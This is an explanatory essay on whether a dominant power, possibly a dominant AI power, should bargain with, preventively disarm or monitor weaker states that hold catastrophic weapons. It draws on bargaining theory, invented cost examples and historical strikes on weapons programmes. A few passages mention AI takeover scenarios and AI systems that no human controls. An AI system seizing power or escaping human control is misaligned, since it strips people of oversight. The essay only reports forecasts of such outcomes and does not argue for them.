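# Disarming or watching potential threateners in advance, instead of bargaining with them

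## What is the choice between bargaining with a threatener and disarming it?

A government that faces a weaker opponent with a terrible weapon can wait for a threat and respond by conceding, refusing or fighting, or it can take away the opponent's means of threatening beforehand. States have faced this choice mostly over nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. Writers on existential risk, and more recently on AI strategy, have considered a more extreme case, in which one actor, the dominant AI power, pulls far ahead of everyone else through advanced AI while weaker actors keep or gain the ability to cause a catastrophe. A threatener is a weaker actor that can do catastrophic harm and may demand concessions for not doing it.

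David Matolcsi, who works at the European AI Office and writes in a personal capacity, describes such a case in his 2026 post "Pause (at least) after unipolarity". He starts from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040. They do this through a verified deal, as the short summary *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains. By the end, countries are handing power to AI systems they trust. Matolcsi thinks the story skips a step, because several of those countries still have nuclear missiles and he doubts that all nine nuclear powers would go along. He also expects new science and industry to eventually let small states build weapons of mass destruction, either to protect their sovereignty or to extract concessions. His example is an imagined biological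 weapons programme in Eritrea.

Matolcsi thinks a country that might build biological weapons can be dealt with in two ways, by defending against the weapons or by stopping the country from building them. He once asked a prominent AI safety researcher how superintelligences would protect people from biological weapons. The researcher suggested that people might live for a while in bunkers, which robots could make big and comfortable. When Matolcsi objected that voters would hate this, the researcher proposed injecting everyone with nanobots, microscopic machines that would fight off any illness. Matolcsi expects voters to hate that too. If their leaders explain that a foreign weapons programme makes the injections necessary, voters will ask why nobody stops the programme. So he thinks the leading coalition would more likely choose preventive military intervention, and would use large numbers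 of AI systems to watch the country and make sure it builds nothing terrible.

Matolcsi bases that forecast on his own judgement of voters and one conversation, and offers no polling. He also compares the most repellent form of defence with the cleanest form of prevention. One commenter replied that protection could work through the surrounding environment, without syringes. Voters who refuse an injection might also refuse a war in the Horn of Africa followed by permanent surveillance. The argument is stronger if it claims only that defences against disease burden the defender's own population, while stopping the programme mostly burdens foreigners, who have no vote.

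Matolcsi hopes that every country could join the regime voluntarily, with a guarantee of its sovereignty, and that nuclear states would get something extra for dismantling their arsenals, perhaps a larger share of resources than similar countries without such weapons. Only the weapons of those who refuse would need to be disabled by force. He finds even this prospect alarming and would prefer that nations agree to pause AI development. *Freeing Thucydides*, a self-described speculative post, describes a similar bargain in which rivals who cannot predict who would win a contest give up hard power for whatever they can get in return, and AI systems enforce the deal. Bargaining and disarming therefore overlap when a state is paid to scrap its arsenal, since this removes its capacity to threaten, while paying it only to hold its fire leaves that capacity in place.

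### Who dominates, and who threatens

Matolcsi's dominant power is a coalition, but it could be a single state. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, think there is some chance that the United States will acquire AI that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks well before other countries do, because it already has several advantages and a small lead might compound. A company could lead instead. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *The AI Balance of Power*, warns that laboratories with superintelligence could seize power through cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons. Patell and Guest see companies and the state as less separate, because the US government can buy what companies build, and foreign governments may assume the two are closely linked even when they aren't.

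The dominant power might also be an AI system that no human controls. The LessWrong post *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* gives a 58% probability to a catastrophe that destroys or disempowers humanity, typically through AI takeover, and about 17% to lasting dominance by one nation. These figures come from multiplying one person's round guesses, so they show little more than how seriously that person takes the possibility of AI takeover.

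The extreme form of such a lead is a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest use the term for the ability to get one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry describes it as "complete world domination" and notes that a technology sufficient for this in the year 1000 might not be today. Patell and Guest think it far from clear that anyone can get such an advantage, because the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below disastrous levels. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) similarly says that the leader must undermine a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation.

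A power that fully met this condition against everyone would have no threateners left to bargain with. A power faces the choice between bargaining and disarming when it could defeat almost any army but would still suffer terribly if one hidden weapon survived.

Weapons differ in how easily others can find them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom noted in *Existential Risks* (2002) that nuclear weapons need rare isotopes or large, recognisable plants. He was more pessimistic about biology, because he could not see how anyone would contain the knowledge produced by open research. Criminals can already carry out cyberattacks, and ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays, is a common, small-scale example of the same problem. AI systems can also serve as the weapon. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) raises the possibility that coercion with AI-controlled weapons will become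 more common if their owners can make credible threats that depend on complicated demands.

### Preventive, preemptive, counterproliferation

A preemptive strike tries to forestall an attack that the striker believes is imminent, for example by hitting missiles while the enemy fuels them. A preventive strike comes when no attack is imminent and aims at a capability or threat that may arise later, for example by hitting the missile factory five years earlier. Disarming a threatener in advance is nearly always preventive, though governments tend to call it preemptive, which makes it sound like self-defence. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the George W. Bush administration widened American policy to include "preemptive" force against weapons of mass destruction. The quotation marks are in the Congressional Research Service's *Counterproliferation in U.S. Policy* (2025).

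Counterproliferation covers active measures, including sabotage and force, to stop or reverse the spread of such weapons. The US Department of Defense has used the term since the 1990s. The Congressional Research Service lists intelligence work, cyber operations, special forces and the interception of shipments among the tools. Nonproliferation, by contrast, works through treaties, international organisations, sanctions and export controls. In its 2023 strategy, the Department of Defense committed to acting with partners whenever possible and "unilaterally if necessary".

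### Five responses

A dominant AI power that faces a threatener can concede, refuse and deter, defend against the threat, disarm the threatener in advance, or monitor it. It can combine these options, but each requires different knowledge and capabilities.

To concede sensibly, the target of a threat has to know what the threatener wants, whether it can really do the harm, and whether it will keep its side of the deal afterwards. The target also needs something worth handing over. Being reliable helps the threatener. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that ransomware works better when the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the data. Similarly, if a state threatened others with a virus, conceding would make more sense the more they could trust its promises, so the state would gain more by making threats.

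Refusing to pay works if the threatener is bluffing or fears retaliation. The dominant power has to know who would be behind an attack and what that actor fears losing, and others have to believe that it will refuse to pay and will retaliate if attacked. Being strong is not enough to convince them. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) reviews the debate on nuclear coercion, including Sechser and Fuhrmann's argument that nuclear threats may lack credibility even against states without nuclear weapons, because carrying them out would do the state making them so much political, economic and social harm. A small state's threat to start an epidemic may not be credible for the same reason. That is a reason to refuse its demands, but if the threat is real, refusing could lead to the epidemic.

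One way to make refusal believable is to commit beforehand, for instance by building an AI negotiator that never gives in to threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) contrasts this with giving the agent a surrogate goal. The designers make the agent care about the surrogate as much as its original goal, hoping that threats will target the surrogate instead. Unlike a flat refusal, this leaves the other party no worse off. But a surrogate goal also has to be credible, and it is hard to see what surrogate a city threatened with disease could offer.

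A great advantage of defence is that the dominant power doesn't need to know who the threatener is. It does need to know what kinds of weapon may come, and to have protection in place for everybody before they arrive. Bostrom doubted that this would happen in time for the technology he feared most, self-replicating nanobots that could eat up the biosphere. He thought they would be considerably easier to develop than an effective defence, leaving a period of vulnerability before the defence was ready. As a biological example, he mentioned a mousepox virus that Australian researchers had accidentally made deadlier, which killed half of the vaccinated mice.

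To disarm a potential threatener in advance, the dominant power has to know where every weapon and important facility is, because the other side may use whatever survives. It has to destroy or disable them before the other side can react, and then stop it from rebuilding. The threatener's intentions matter less than they do in bargaining, which is a large part of the appeal for a government that cannot tell what they are. Sometimes the threat of force is enough to secure an agreement to disarm. In 2013 Syria accepted an agreement on chemical disarmament after President Obama threatened force, before Congress had voted on his request to use it. The result did not last, and in April 2017 the United States struck a Syrian airfield over another chemical attack.

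Monitoring postpones the violence, perhaps permanently. The dominant power watches for preparations and intervenes only when it sees them. It must know what preparations look like, be able to detect them anywhere they might occur, and have the means to stop them quickly. Monitoring scarce materials or machines may be enough if a weapon depends on them. Otherwise, the power has to monitor people too. It can also learn of a threat long before it acts. According to *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, two years passed between a defector's revelation of the secret Soviet biological weapons programme and the first foreign inspections.

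Disarming and monitoring both need political will as well as means. *The Closing Window* (2026) discusses this problem for international limits on AI. In an extreme case, leaders might have to enforce the limits by force, as in the most drastic counterproliferation efforts, and they might be unwilling to do so. The paper's counterargument is that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably be worried enough to enforce the limits on others. That seems right for a danger that frightens everyone equally, but it is less convincing for a small state's deterrent, which frightens some neighbours and suits others.

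### Why act before there is a threat

The first reason is that some actors cannot be deterred. Bostrom's examples were suicidal regimes, terrorists, hate groups and lone psychopaths. No offer will dissuade a person who wants the harm for its own sake, and such a person does not fear punishment. Bostrom later based his vulnerable world hypothesis partly on this point. The hypothesis holds that some level of technology makes the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless policing and global governance become far stronger.

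But Matolcsi's small state plainly wants to survive, since it builds the weapon to protect its sovereignty and has a capital, an army and an economy to lose. The case for disarming it has to rest instead on the risk that payment can invite further demands. After the first payment the state still has the weapon and can ask again, and no promise it makes fully removes that temptation (bargaining theorists call this a commitment problem). Other states will also have seen that such weapons bring in money. Bostrom saw a related difficulty with treaties. Even if everybody would gain from a treaty that everybody signed, strategic bargaining could make it infeasible to bribe all the irresponsible parties into signing.

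He then turned to force, and a section of his paper, whose first version dates from 2001, recommends "a last-resort readiness for preemptive action". He argued that consensus among the world's states is slow and often impossible, so a powerful nation or a coalition may have to act alone, for its own good and the common good, and may have to infringe another country's sovereignty. Under the definitions above, this would be preventive action, because he allowed it against a country that had not yet started any violence.

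In Bostrom's test case, a leading laboratory has just developed an assembler, a device that can build a large range of structures to atomic precision. Dangerous replicators will be much easier to make with it than any reliable defence, and designs for them may already be on the internet. Most of the underlying research is public, so other laboratories will soon have assemblers too. Sooner or later somebody releases a replicator and destroys the biosphere. Bostrom concluded that the only option was to stop the technology from spreading until countermeasures were ready. Countries would accept thorough monitoring and temporary limits on the uses of assemblers, but not a ban. Those that refused would first face pressure and, if all persuasion failed, force or the threat of it.

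He defended this by arguing that the decision to go ahead without regulation was itself an act of aggression that put the world at greater risk than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. He thought the intervention should be no greater than necessary, and that it might be right to compensate the people of the offending country, many of whom would bear little or no responsibility for their leaders' actions. He wanted the public to think about the case early, because democracies find it hard to act decisively before a visible demonstration of the danger, and in this case the demonstration might leave no chance to act.

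Bostrom's conclusion is hard to resist if we assume, as he did, that inaction would very probably destroy humankind, that defence would lag, and that persuasion had already failed. Few real weapons programmes meet all three conditions. He wrote that a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not be an existential risk, so his argument for overriding sovereignty does not obviously apply to a state with a modest nuclear arsenal, or to one with a virus that would kill millions and then burn out. His holdout also differs from a threatener because it wants the technology itself and makes no demands. Apart from the remark about bribes, Bostrom did not consider whether meeting a threatener's demands might do less harm than the strike.

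## When does disarming in advance cost less than bargaining?

Political scientists have mostly studied this choice with two ordinary states in mind. They start from the observation that war destroys lives and property, so two governments that could foresee how a war would end could agree on that outcome beforehand and avoid the losses. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) asked what prevents such agreements.

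In Fearon's illustration, two players have to split $100. They can also go to war, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each player (half of $100, less $20), so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. More generally, suppose that state A would win with probability p and that war would cost the two states c_A and c_B, as fractions of the value of what they are fighting over. Both then prefer peace if A's share lies between p − c_A and p + c_B. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. It exists whenever war costs something, as long as leaders don't enjoy gambling and can divide the stakes or even things out with side payments.

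A catastrophic weapon can be worth having even if it can't win a war, because it can make a stronger opponent concede more. Suppose, to vary Fearon's example, that two players are dividing $100 and the stronger would win a war 95 times in 100. If war would cost it $20, it expects $75 from fighting, so it will concede at most $25. If the weaker player then gets a weapon that raises the stronger player's cost of war to $80, the stronger player expects only $15 from fighting and would concede up to $85. Both players now prefer more of the possible splits to war, so a deal should be easier to find, but all the new ones leave the stronger player with less than $75.

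Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that in standard models of this kind a well-informed state always prefers appeasement to war, however much it has to concede. He thinks this gives a strange reading of history, since Britain went to war in 1939 because it had become increasingly confident that it faced someone it was unwilling to satisfy, not because it had underestimated Hitler's demands and offered too little.

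Fearon found two convincing reasons why rational governments might miss a deal. One is that each side knows things about its own strength or resolve that the other doesn't, and gains by hiding or exaggerating them. If both players in the $100 game are sure they would win, each expects $80 from war, and no split can satisfy both. Talking may not resolve the disagreement. Before the war of 1904, Japan understood the military balance much better than Russia did, but Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of the Japanese army, and explaining the plan of attack might have ruined it. A threatener with a hidden weapon has a similar problem, because proof that the weapon exists may also help the dominant power find it. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, conclude that when the two sides have different information about the balance of power, no bargaining procedure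 can guarantee peace.

### How a shift of power destroys the deal

Fearon's other reason, the commitment problem, provides the main argument for acting early. A state that is weak today but will soon have a terrible weapon would gladly promise to keep its demands modest forever if its stronger rival did not attack now. But both sides know that it will want better terms once it has the weapon.

Powell worked out how large the shift has to be. In the model, two actors divide a benefit worth 1 in every period. A benefit in the next period counts for δ times as much as one today, where the discount factor δ is a little below 1, so the whole stream is worth B = 1/(1 − δ). M₁(t) and M₂(t) are the amounts that actors 1 and 2 could each secure from time t onwards by using force. Force wastes part of the stream, so M₁(t) + M₂(t) < B.

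Let actor 1 be the rising threatener and actor 2 the dominant power. To prevent an attack now, the threatener must leave the dominant power with at least M₂(t). It can give up everything in the current period, which is worth 1. But from the next period on it could take M₁(t+1) by force, so nobody would believe a promise to live on less. The most it can offer from the future is therefore B − M₁(t+1), discounted by δ. If this whole package is worth less than M₂(t), the dominant power attacks. Rearranging the terms gives Powell's condition for war:

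δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left side is how much more the threatener will be able to take by force one period later. The right side is what the two actors would together lose by fighting. Bargaining fails when the shift of power in a single period is larger than that loss. A slower shift of the same total size may leave room for a deal, because the actors can adjust their terms as they go.

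If both sides are very patient, the condition for war simplifies to Δ(1 − d) > d, where d is the fraction of the benefits that war would destroy and Δ is the coming rise in the threatener's chance of winning. If war would destroy a fifth of the benefits, that chance has to rise by more than 25 percentage points for war to follow, but a rise of about 5.3 points is enough if war would destroy only a twentieth. A dominant power that expects to win with little destruction will therefore fight over quite small shifts in power.

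Robert Schub's *Unfair Fights* reaches a related result by letting the cost of war depend on the opponent, since a war with Nauru would cost less than one with China. He tested it on 113 cases of rivals with nuclear programmes and 16 shifts in capability between major powers. Moving from a roughly equal pair, Egypt and Iraq, to a very unequal one, the United States and Iraq, raised the probability of preventive conflict by 21 percentage points, from a baseline of 16 per cent. Schub warns that such shifts in capability don't happen at random. If inequality also influences which states start weapons programmes, the 21 points may partly reflect that.

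Powell shows that the same condition explains two other kinds of breakdown. If striking first brings a large advantage, then choosing to talk shifts power to the other side by giving it the chance to strike first. When a surprise attack could wipe out an arsenal, both its owner and the dominant power are tempted to strike first. Fearon doubted that this temptation often causes wars by itself. Even the European leaders of July 1914, who had extreme views about the value of attacking first, had previously lived at peace with the same military technology.

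The other kind involves concessions that make the recipient stronger, such as a mountain pass, or money that it can spend on weapons. Powell describes an earlier result of Fearon's in which the states never fight over such concessions, so long as each one shifts power only slightly. The state that is gaining power makes a series of demands, each just small enough that the other is no worse off yielding than fighting, so the other yields every time, even though more demands will follow. War comes only if a concession produces a sudden jump in power. A patient threatener could therefore extract a great deal without ever provoking a strike.

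Powell's last mechanism can lead to war even without a shift of power, because deterring an enemy costs money every year and a successful war ends the expense. In his model, if attackers have no special advantage and both states are very patient, at least one of them prefers war once fighting would destroy a smaller share of resources than the two together spend on arms. President Eisenhower considered starting a war for this reason in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force, though the United States never did so. He wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of staying ahead indefinitely might drive the country to war or into some form of dictatorship. In that case, he thought, they would have to ask whether their duty to future generations required starting the war at the best available moment.

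In *Containing Rogues* (2018), Coe applies the idea to unequal opponents. A strong state may find containing a weak adversary so expensive that war looks cheaper. For a dominant AI power, the yearly cost of containment would include surveillance of a threatener and any vaccines or shelters the dominant power built to protect against attack.

### Hidden arming and mistaken attacks

In the simplest models of preventive war, power shifts without anyone deciding it, as when one economy outgrows another. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, object that most large and rapid shifts come from a decision to build up military power, and that threats can influence that decision. Kocher, in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, gives the example of Japan and West Germany in the 1980s. Both economies were growing fast relative to America's, but neither country chose to build a powerful military,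 and the United States never saw their growth as a security threat.

A weapons programme takes time, and a stronger state can attack before it produces a weapon. If the stronger state can see the programme, the weaker one knows that starting it will bring an attack, so it doesn't start. Debs and Monteiro conclude that perfectly visible arming leads to peace. War becomes possible when the weaker state has a chance of finishing a weapon in secret, before the stronger state can stop it.

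Their basic model has two periods. In the first, the target decides whether to pay for weapons that will improve its position in the second. The dominant power detects this investment with some probability. It never gets a false alarm, but seeing nothing doesn't prove that the target isn't arming. The dominant power then makes an offer or attacks. If the weapons would bring the target less than they cost, the target doesn't buy them. If the two sides' combined losses from war would exceed what the weapons would shift between them, the dominant power tolerates the arming.

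When neither of these holds, the target stays unarmed if its gain from having weapons, multiplied by its chance of escaping detection, is no more than the weapons cost. If it is more, the target sometimes arms, and the dominant power sometimes attacks even though it has detected nothing.

This example applies invented numbers to the formulas in Debs and Monteiro's online appendix. The weapons would shift 0.4 of the stakes to the target, and building them would use up 0.1. War would destroy 0.2, and the dominant power detects half of all programmes. With these numbers, the target arms two-thirds of the time. When the dominant power detects no programme, it attacks half the time, and a quarter of all its attacks hit a target that isn't arming. If it could detect more than three-quarters of programmes, the target would no longer benefit from arming, so it wouldn't arm and there would be no war.

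If the dominant power again detects half of all programmes but war wastes only 0.1, attacking is more tempting, so the target arms only 40 per cent of the time. The dominant power still attacks half the time when it sees nothing, because that rate depends on what arming is worth to the target, not on how much war wastes. Half of all its attacks now hit an unarmed target.

In the longer version of the model, a more effective attack costs less per year of safety because it sets the target back for more years. This is the reasoning behind Debs and Monteiro's finding that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to be fought against states that aren't arming. Better detection makes these wars rarer and reduces the share that are mistaken. Governments don't decide at random whether to attack, so the percentages above shouldn't be taken literally. But a dominant power that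 improved its weapons faster than its intelligence would have reason to worry that a larger share of its preventive wars would be mistaken.

Debs and Monteiro apply their theory to the Iraq war of 2003. The political scientist David Lake, who had explained that war as a commitment problem, replied on the blog Duck of Minerva. He welcomed the model but thought it left out much of what had gone wrong. Lake thought everyone in the Bush administration was convinced that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction, so he questioned whether there was any uncertainty. Saddam Hussein could have tried to show that he had no active programmes, but being vague helped him deter Iran and possible rebels at home. The administration also counted removing Saddam as success and made no realistic estimate of what governing Iraq afterwards would cost. Lake suspected that this may have been deliberate, since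 a realistic estimate would have lost the administration public support.

Better sensors may not solve the problem. They reduce mistakes if leaders change their minds when the sensors find nothing and the target isn't deliberately keeping its neighbours guessing. Estimates of a strike's cost may also come from people who want to carry it out.

### Striking late, or buying the programme off

A dominant power can wait before attacking another state's nuclear programme. In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, Bas and Coe (2016) model a state that imperfectly observes another's progress towards a weapon. If the two reach no deal, the observer waits until a weapon seems imminent and then attacks. The programme has two stages, and the observer attacks if it detects the second. It may also attack after enough periods without news.

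Bas and Coe show in their appendix that the observer's level of suspicion depends on which stage is harder. If completing the weapon is at least as hard as reaching the second stage, a long period without news eventually makes the observer almost certain that the programme is in that stage. If completing it is easier, the absence of a finished weapon is mildly reassuring, and suspicion levels off. The observer can still act too late, because once the other state has the weapon, no more wars occur in the model and the observer makes the concessions that the new balance of power requires.

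Bas and Coe also find that policies meant to delay programmes or improve monitoring may encourage proliferation. This seems to conflict with Debs and Monteiro's result that better detection reduces war. A likely reason for Bas and Coe's finding is that an observer confident of its warning time tolerates early work that it would otherwise have attacked, and some of the programmes it tolerates succeed. Monitoring would then deter arming only if the observer were ready to act on early evidence.

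The alternative to disarming a state is to offer it concessions to stop its weapons programme. In *Give Peace a (Second) Chance* (2018), Bas and Coe argue that such a deal is possible only if damaging conflict would occur without it. A deal is most likely either early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when success seems near. Sanctions would back an early deal, while the threat of immediate attack would enforce a late one, which has to be more generous. A state that expects the more generous offer will refuse the early one and keep working. The ability to disarm a state by force therefore helps to make a deal possible, but it can also lead the state to hold out for better terms.

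Debs and Monteiro also argue that making concessions to keep a state unarmed makes war more attractive. Its rival must make these concessions every year, whereas a successful attack would keep the state unarmed without them. In some cases, a more patient state demands larger concessions, possibly more than its rival will make.

William Spaniel is more hopeful about bargaining in *Bargaining over the Bomb* (2019). Weapons are expensive to build, so a rival can offer a state most of what the weapons would bring, and both end up better off. The state has little reason to break the deal while the concessions continue, and the rival keeps making them because the state could build the weapons if they stopped. Such deals work best before the weapon exists. A threatener that has already made a deadly virus has no building costs left to save, and payment can only persuade it not to use the virus or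 to give it up.

The comparison also depends on how much threateners gain from their threats. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 200 military threats made between 1918 and 2001 that demanded some change from another state. Nuclear states did not succeed more often than others. Sechser and Fuhrmann point out that nuclear threats have doubtful credibility and that nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing territory. If threats of engineered disease fare no better, a dominant power would lose less by bargaining than the models suggest. The evidence is limited, however, because a list of threats leaves out concessions made quietly to avoid one, and because a desperate regime may care less about the consequences of carrying out its threat.

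### A worked comparison

In an invented example, the dominant power loses 20 by striking, and the strike destroys the threatener's weapon with probability 0.9. If the strike fails, the threatener retaliates half the time and does damage of 1,000. The dominant power's expected loss from striking is therefore 20 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 70.

Suppose instead that the dominant power pays the threatener 2 a year. Each year there is still a 0.05 per cent chance that the threatener does the same damage, through an accident or a change of heart, which adds an expected 0.5 a year. At a discount factor of 0.95, a yearly cost of 2.5 is worth 2.5/(1 − 0.95) = 50 in total, so paying is cheaper than striking. But if the strike succeeds with probability 0.99, its expected cost falls to 25 and striking is cheaper. The two options cost the same at a success rate of 94 per cent.

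Other changes matter about as much:

| Assumptions | Cost of striking | Cost of paying |
|---|---:|---:|
| 90% success | 70 | 50 |
| 99% success | 25 | 50 |
| 99% success, but a new strike is needed every ten years | 62 | 50 |
| 90% success, and the demand grows by 2% a year | 70 | 75 |
| 90% success, with a discount factor of 0.97 | 70 | 83 |

A very reliable strike can thus lose its advantage if the threatener rebuilds within a decade. Even the less reliable strike is worthwhile if the demand grows slowly, as the commitment problem suggests it might. It is also worthwhile if the dominant power is patient, because a power that expects to last for centuries gives more weight to payments far in the future.

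A larger possible catastrophe can favour either paying or striking, depending on how likely the strike is to succeed. At 90 per cent success, the strike carries a 5 per cent risk of disaster, while the yearly risk under payment adds up, after discounting, to about 1 per cent, so a more destructive weapon strengthens the case for paying. Above 98 per cent success, the strike carries the smaller risk, and a more destructive weapon strengthens the case for striking. Two governments that agreed on how dangerous a weapon was could therefore reach opposite conclusions if one had slightly more confidence in its air force.

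The sum leaves out what happens after a failed strike. The threatener may still be armed, and the dominant power may have to pay anyway. If the price stays the same, this possibility adds at most 5 to the 70, but a government that has just survived an attempt to disarm it will probably ask for more.

It also assumes that the target is a threatener. A strike in advance costs 20 even if the target would never have threatened anyone, while payment is needed only if a threat appears. With a 99 per cent success rate, the strike is cheaper only if the target is more than 44 per cent likely to become a threatener. With a 90 per cent success rate, waiting is cheaper even if the threat is certain.

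The 20 also leaves out the people killed in the target country. Valuing their losses at 30 would raise the cost of the 99 per cent strike to 55 and make paying the better choice again. The payments cost the dominant power 40 over time, but the threatener receives that 40, so the world as a whole loses only the 10 assigned to the remaining risk, plus whatever harm the threatener does with the money.

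### When other threateners are watching

The discussion so far has assumed that the dominant power faces one opponent and that nobody else learns from the result. Fearon explains why a government may fight over something that isn't worth a war when other states are watching. Those states don't know how averse the leader is to using force. If they take a concession as evidence of strong aversion, they may make demands of their own, and the leader may prefer a damaging war to facing those demands.

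In the invented example, paying the first threatener costs 20 less than a strike with a 90 per cent chance of success. If there is a 40 per cent chance that the payment attracts one imitator, on the same terms, the expected costs of paying and striking are equal. If the payment attracts nine imitators, the payments total 500, and a single strike that frightened all of them off would have cost far less.

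But the strike might not frighten the others. If the dominant power then has to strike all ten, each time with 90 per cent success, it has about a 40 per cent chance of suffering at least one catastrophic retaliation. Paying all ten would carry the same risk over roughly a century. With 99 per cent success, the chance falls to about 5 per cent, the same as from paying all ten for ten years. Disarming everyone therefore requires much more reliable strikes than disarming a single state, unless the first few strikes deter the rest.

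Threateners can have reputations to protect as well. Fearon mentions the Finns and the Chechens, who fought losing wars against much larger opponents to become known as hard to subjugate. A threatener that retaliates after a failed strike might likewise hope to discourage the next one. If threateners always retaliated after a failed strike, rather than half the time, the expected cost of the 90 per cent strike would rise from 70 to 120.

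## What have attacks on weapons programmes achieved?

The comparison between striking and paying depended on how likely a strike is to succeed, which can be estimated only from past attacks. There have been few of these, and governments have often declared success before anyone could check. For each attack, it helps to ask what the attacker knew beforehand, what the attack destroyed, what the target did next, and what expense and harm the attack caused.

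### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. They wrecked it, and every aircraft returned. Ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician died. The UN Security Council condemned Israel and the United States briefly withheld some aircraft, but Israel faced few other consequences. The raid went about as well as such a raid can, judged by the physical damage and the consequences for Israel.

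People still disagree about what the attack on the Osirak reactor prevented. Iraq could have used the running reactor to turn ordinary uranium into plutonium for a bomb, or it could have made a bomb from the reactor's fuel, which was highly enriched uranium (uranium with a much higher share of U-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, than natural uranium has). It would have had to do either while being watched by French technicians and by inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks whether states divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.

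The Arms Control Association quotes a 1983 CIA analysis concluding that Iraq could hardly have surrounded the Osirak reactor with uranium to breed plutonium without the IAEA or the French noticing. Iraq did try to divert the French fuel shortly before the 1991 Gulf War, but failed. The political scientist Reiter adds in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. According to Arms Control Wonk (2005), a blog on nuclear policy, Iraqi nuclear scientists have unanimously denied in memoirs and interviews that Osirak was part of a secret weapons programme. They published most of these accounts after the 2003 invasion, when few of them had any reason to confess to such a programme.

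Defenders of the raid trusted the inspectors much less. Air & Space Forces Magazine calls the inspections "patently worthless", because Iraq could reject inspectors it disliked and choose which buildings to show. Soviet and Hungarian inspectors made all the visits, and Iraq kept them out of an Italian-supplied laboratory for reprocessing, the chemical step that extracts plutonium from used fuel. Israeli Prime Minister Menachem Begin wanted the attack, but Ezer Weizman, his defence minister during the early planning, opposed it.

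The strongest evidence about how Iraq responded to the attack on its Osirak reactor comes from *Revisiting Osirak*, by the political scientist Braut-Hegghammer, which draws on several new Iraqi sources. The paper concludes that the attack set off a secret weapons programme where none had existed before, but also forced Iraq to take a slower and technically harder route to a bomb. Iraq gave up on the reactor and turned to enriching uranium. The programme was very inefficient, but a decade later Iraq was on the verge of being able to build a nuclear weapon.

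The usual figures for the growth of Iraq's nuclear programme come from Khidhir Hamza, a nuclear scientist who defected from Iraq. He told CNN in 2003 that the programme had gone from 400 scientists and technicians and a $400 million investment before the raid to 7,000 people and $10 billion after it. UN inspectors and former colleagues have disputed many of his other claims, so he may have exaggerated the growth. But Braut-Hegghammer also describes the programme expanding after the raid.

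Her findings can support either side. Israel gained years by closing the easier route if Iraq would eventually have wanted a bomb anyway, but if the raid created that wish, Israel turned a loosely directed civilian effort into a determined military one. Reiter leans towards the second view and thinks the attack may have increased Saddam Hussein's commitment. In either case, the delay was useful mainly because Saddam invaded Kuwait in 1990, which led to a war and intrusive inspections that nobody had planned in 1981.

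The raid also made the next attack harder. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list. UN inspectors later uncovered more than twenty, sixteen of them major, according to the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993). Six weeks of bombing by the world's strongest air force therefore missed much of the programme. The inspectors found what the bombing had missed because a defeated Iraq had to let them in, and they then supervised its destruction.

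### The Syrian reactor, 2007

Israel had better evidence when it attacked Syria. David Makovsky's *The Silent Strike* (2012) describes how Israeli agents copied photographs from the computer of a senior Syrian nuclear official. They showed an unfinished reactor at al-Kibar, in the eastern desert, that closely resembled the one North Korea uses to make plutonium. Syria had told nobody about the reactor, and it had no obvious use in generating electricity.

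American intelligence agencies had high confidence that the building held a reactor, but low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. President George W. Bush told the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, that he could not justify an attack unless the agencies were more confident about a weapons programme, and he preferred diplomacy. Israel bombed the site alone on the night of 5 September 2007.

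Syria denied that it had lost a reactor, cleared away the rubble and put up another building. It didn't retaliate and, as far as anyone knows, didn't try to build another reactor. Israel had said nothing publicly, partly so that President Bashar al-Assad could pretend that nothing important had happened. Protesting would have been awkward for him because he would have had to explain why he was building a secret reactor. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the destroyed building was very likely a reactor.

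The raid on Syria's reactor is the best case for prevention. The programme depended on a single plant that Syria could not replace without foreign help, and the attackers found it before it held spent fuel. Islamic State captured the surrounding area in 2014, so the raid may also have kept a reactor out of the hands of a group that few governments could have deterred. Nobody planned for that benefit, and the civil war would have made it hard for Syria to build a second reactor anyway. No one has publicly accounted for the uranium fuel that the reactor would have needed.

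### The invasion of Iraq, 2003

American intelligence agencies judged in October 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and, if nobody stopped it, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. UN inspectors returned to Iraq the following month. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion began thirteen days later.

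The 2003 invasion of Iraq overthrew the government but destroyed no arsenal, because Iraq had none. The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States sent to search the country, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and got rid of its chemical stockpile in 1991. Inspections, sanctions and Saddam's fear of discovery had already disarmed the country. The invasion is the clearest example of the mistaken attacks that Debs and Monteiro's model predicts.

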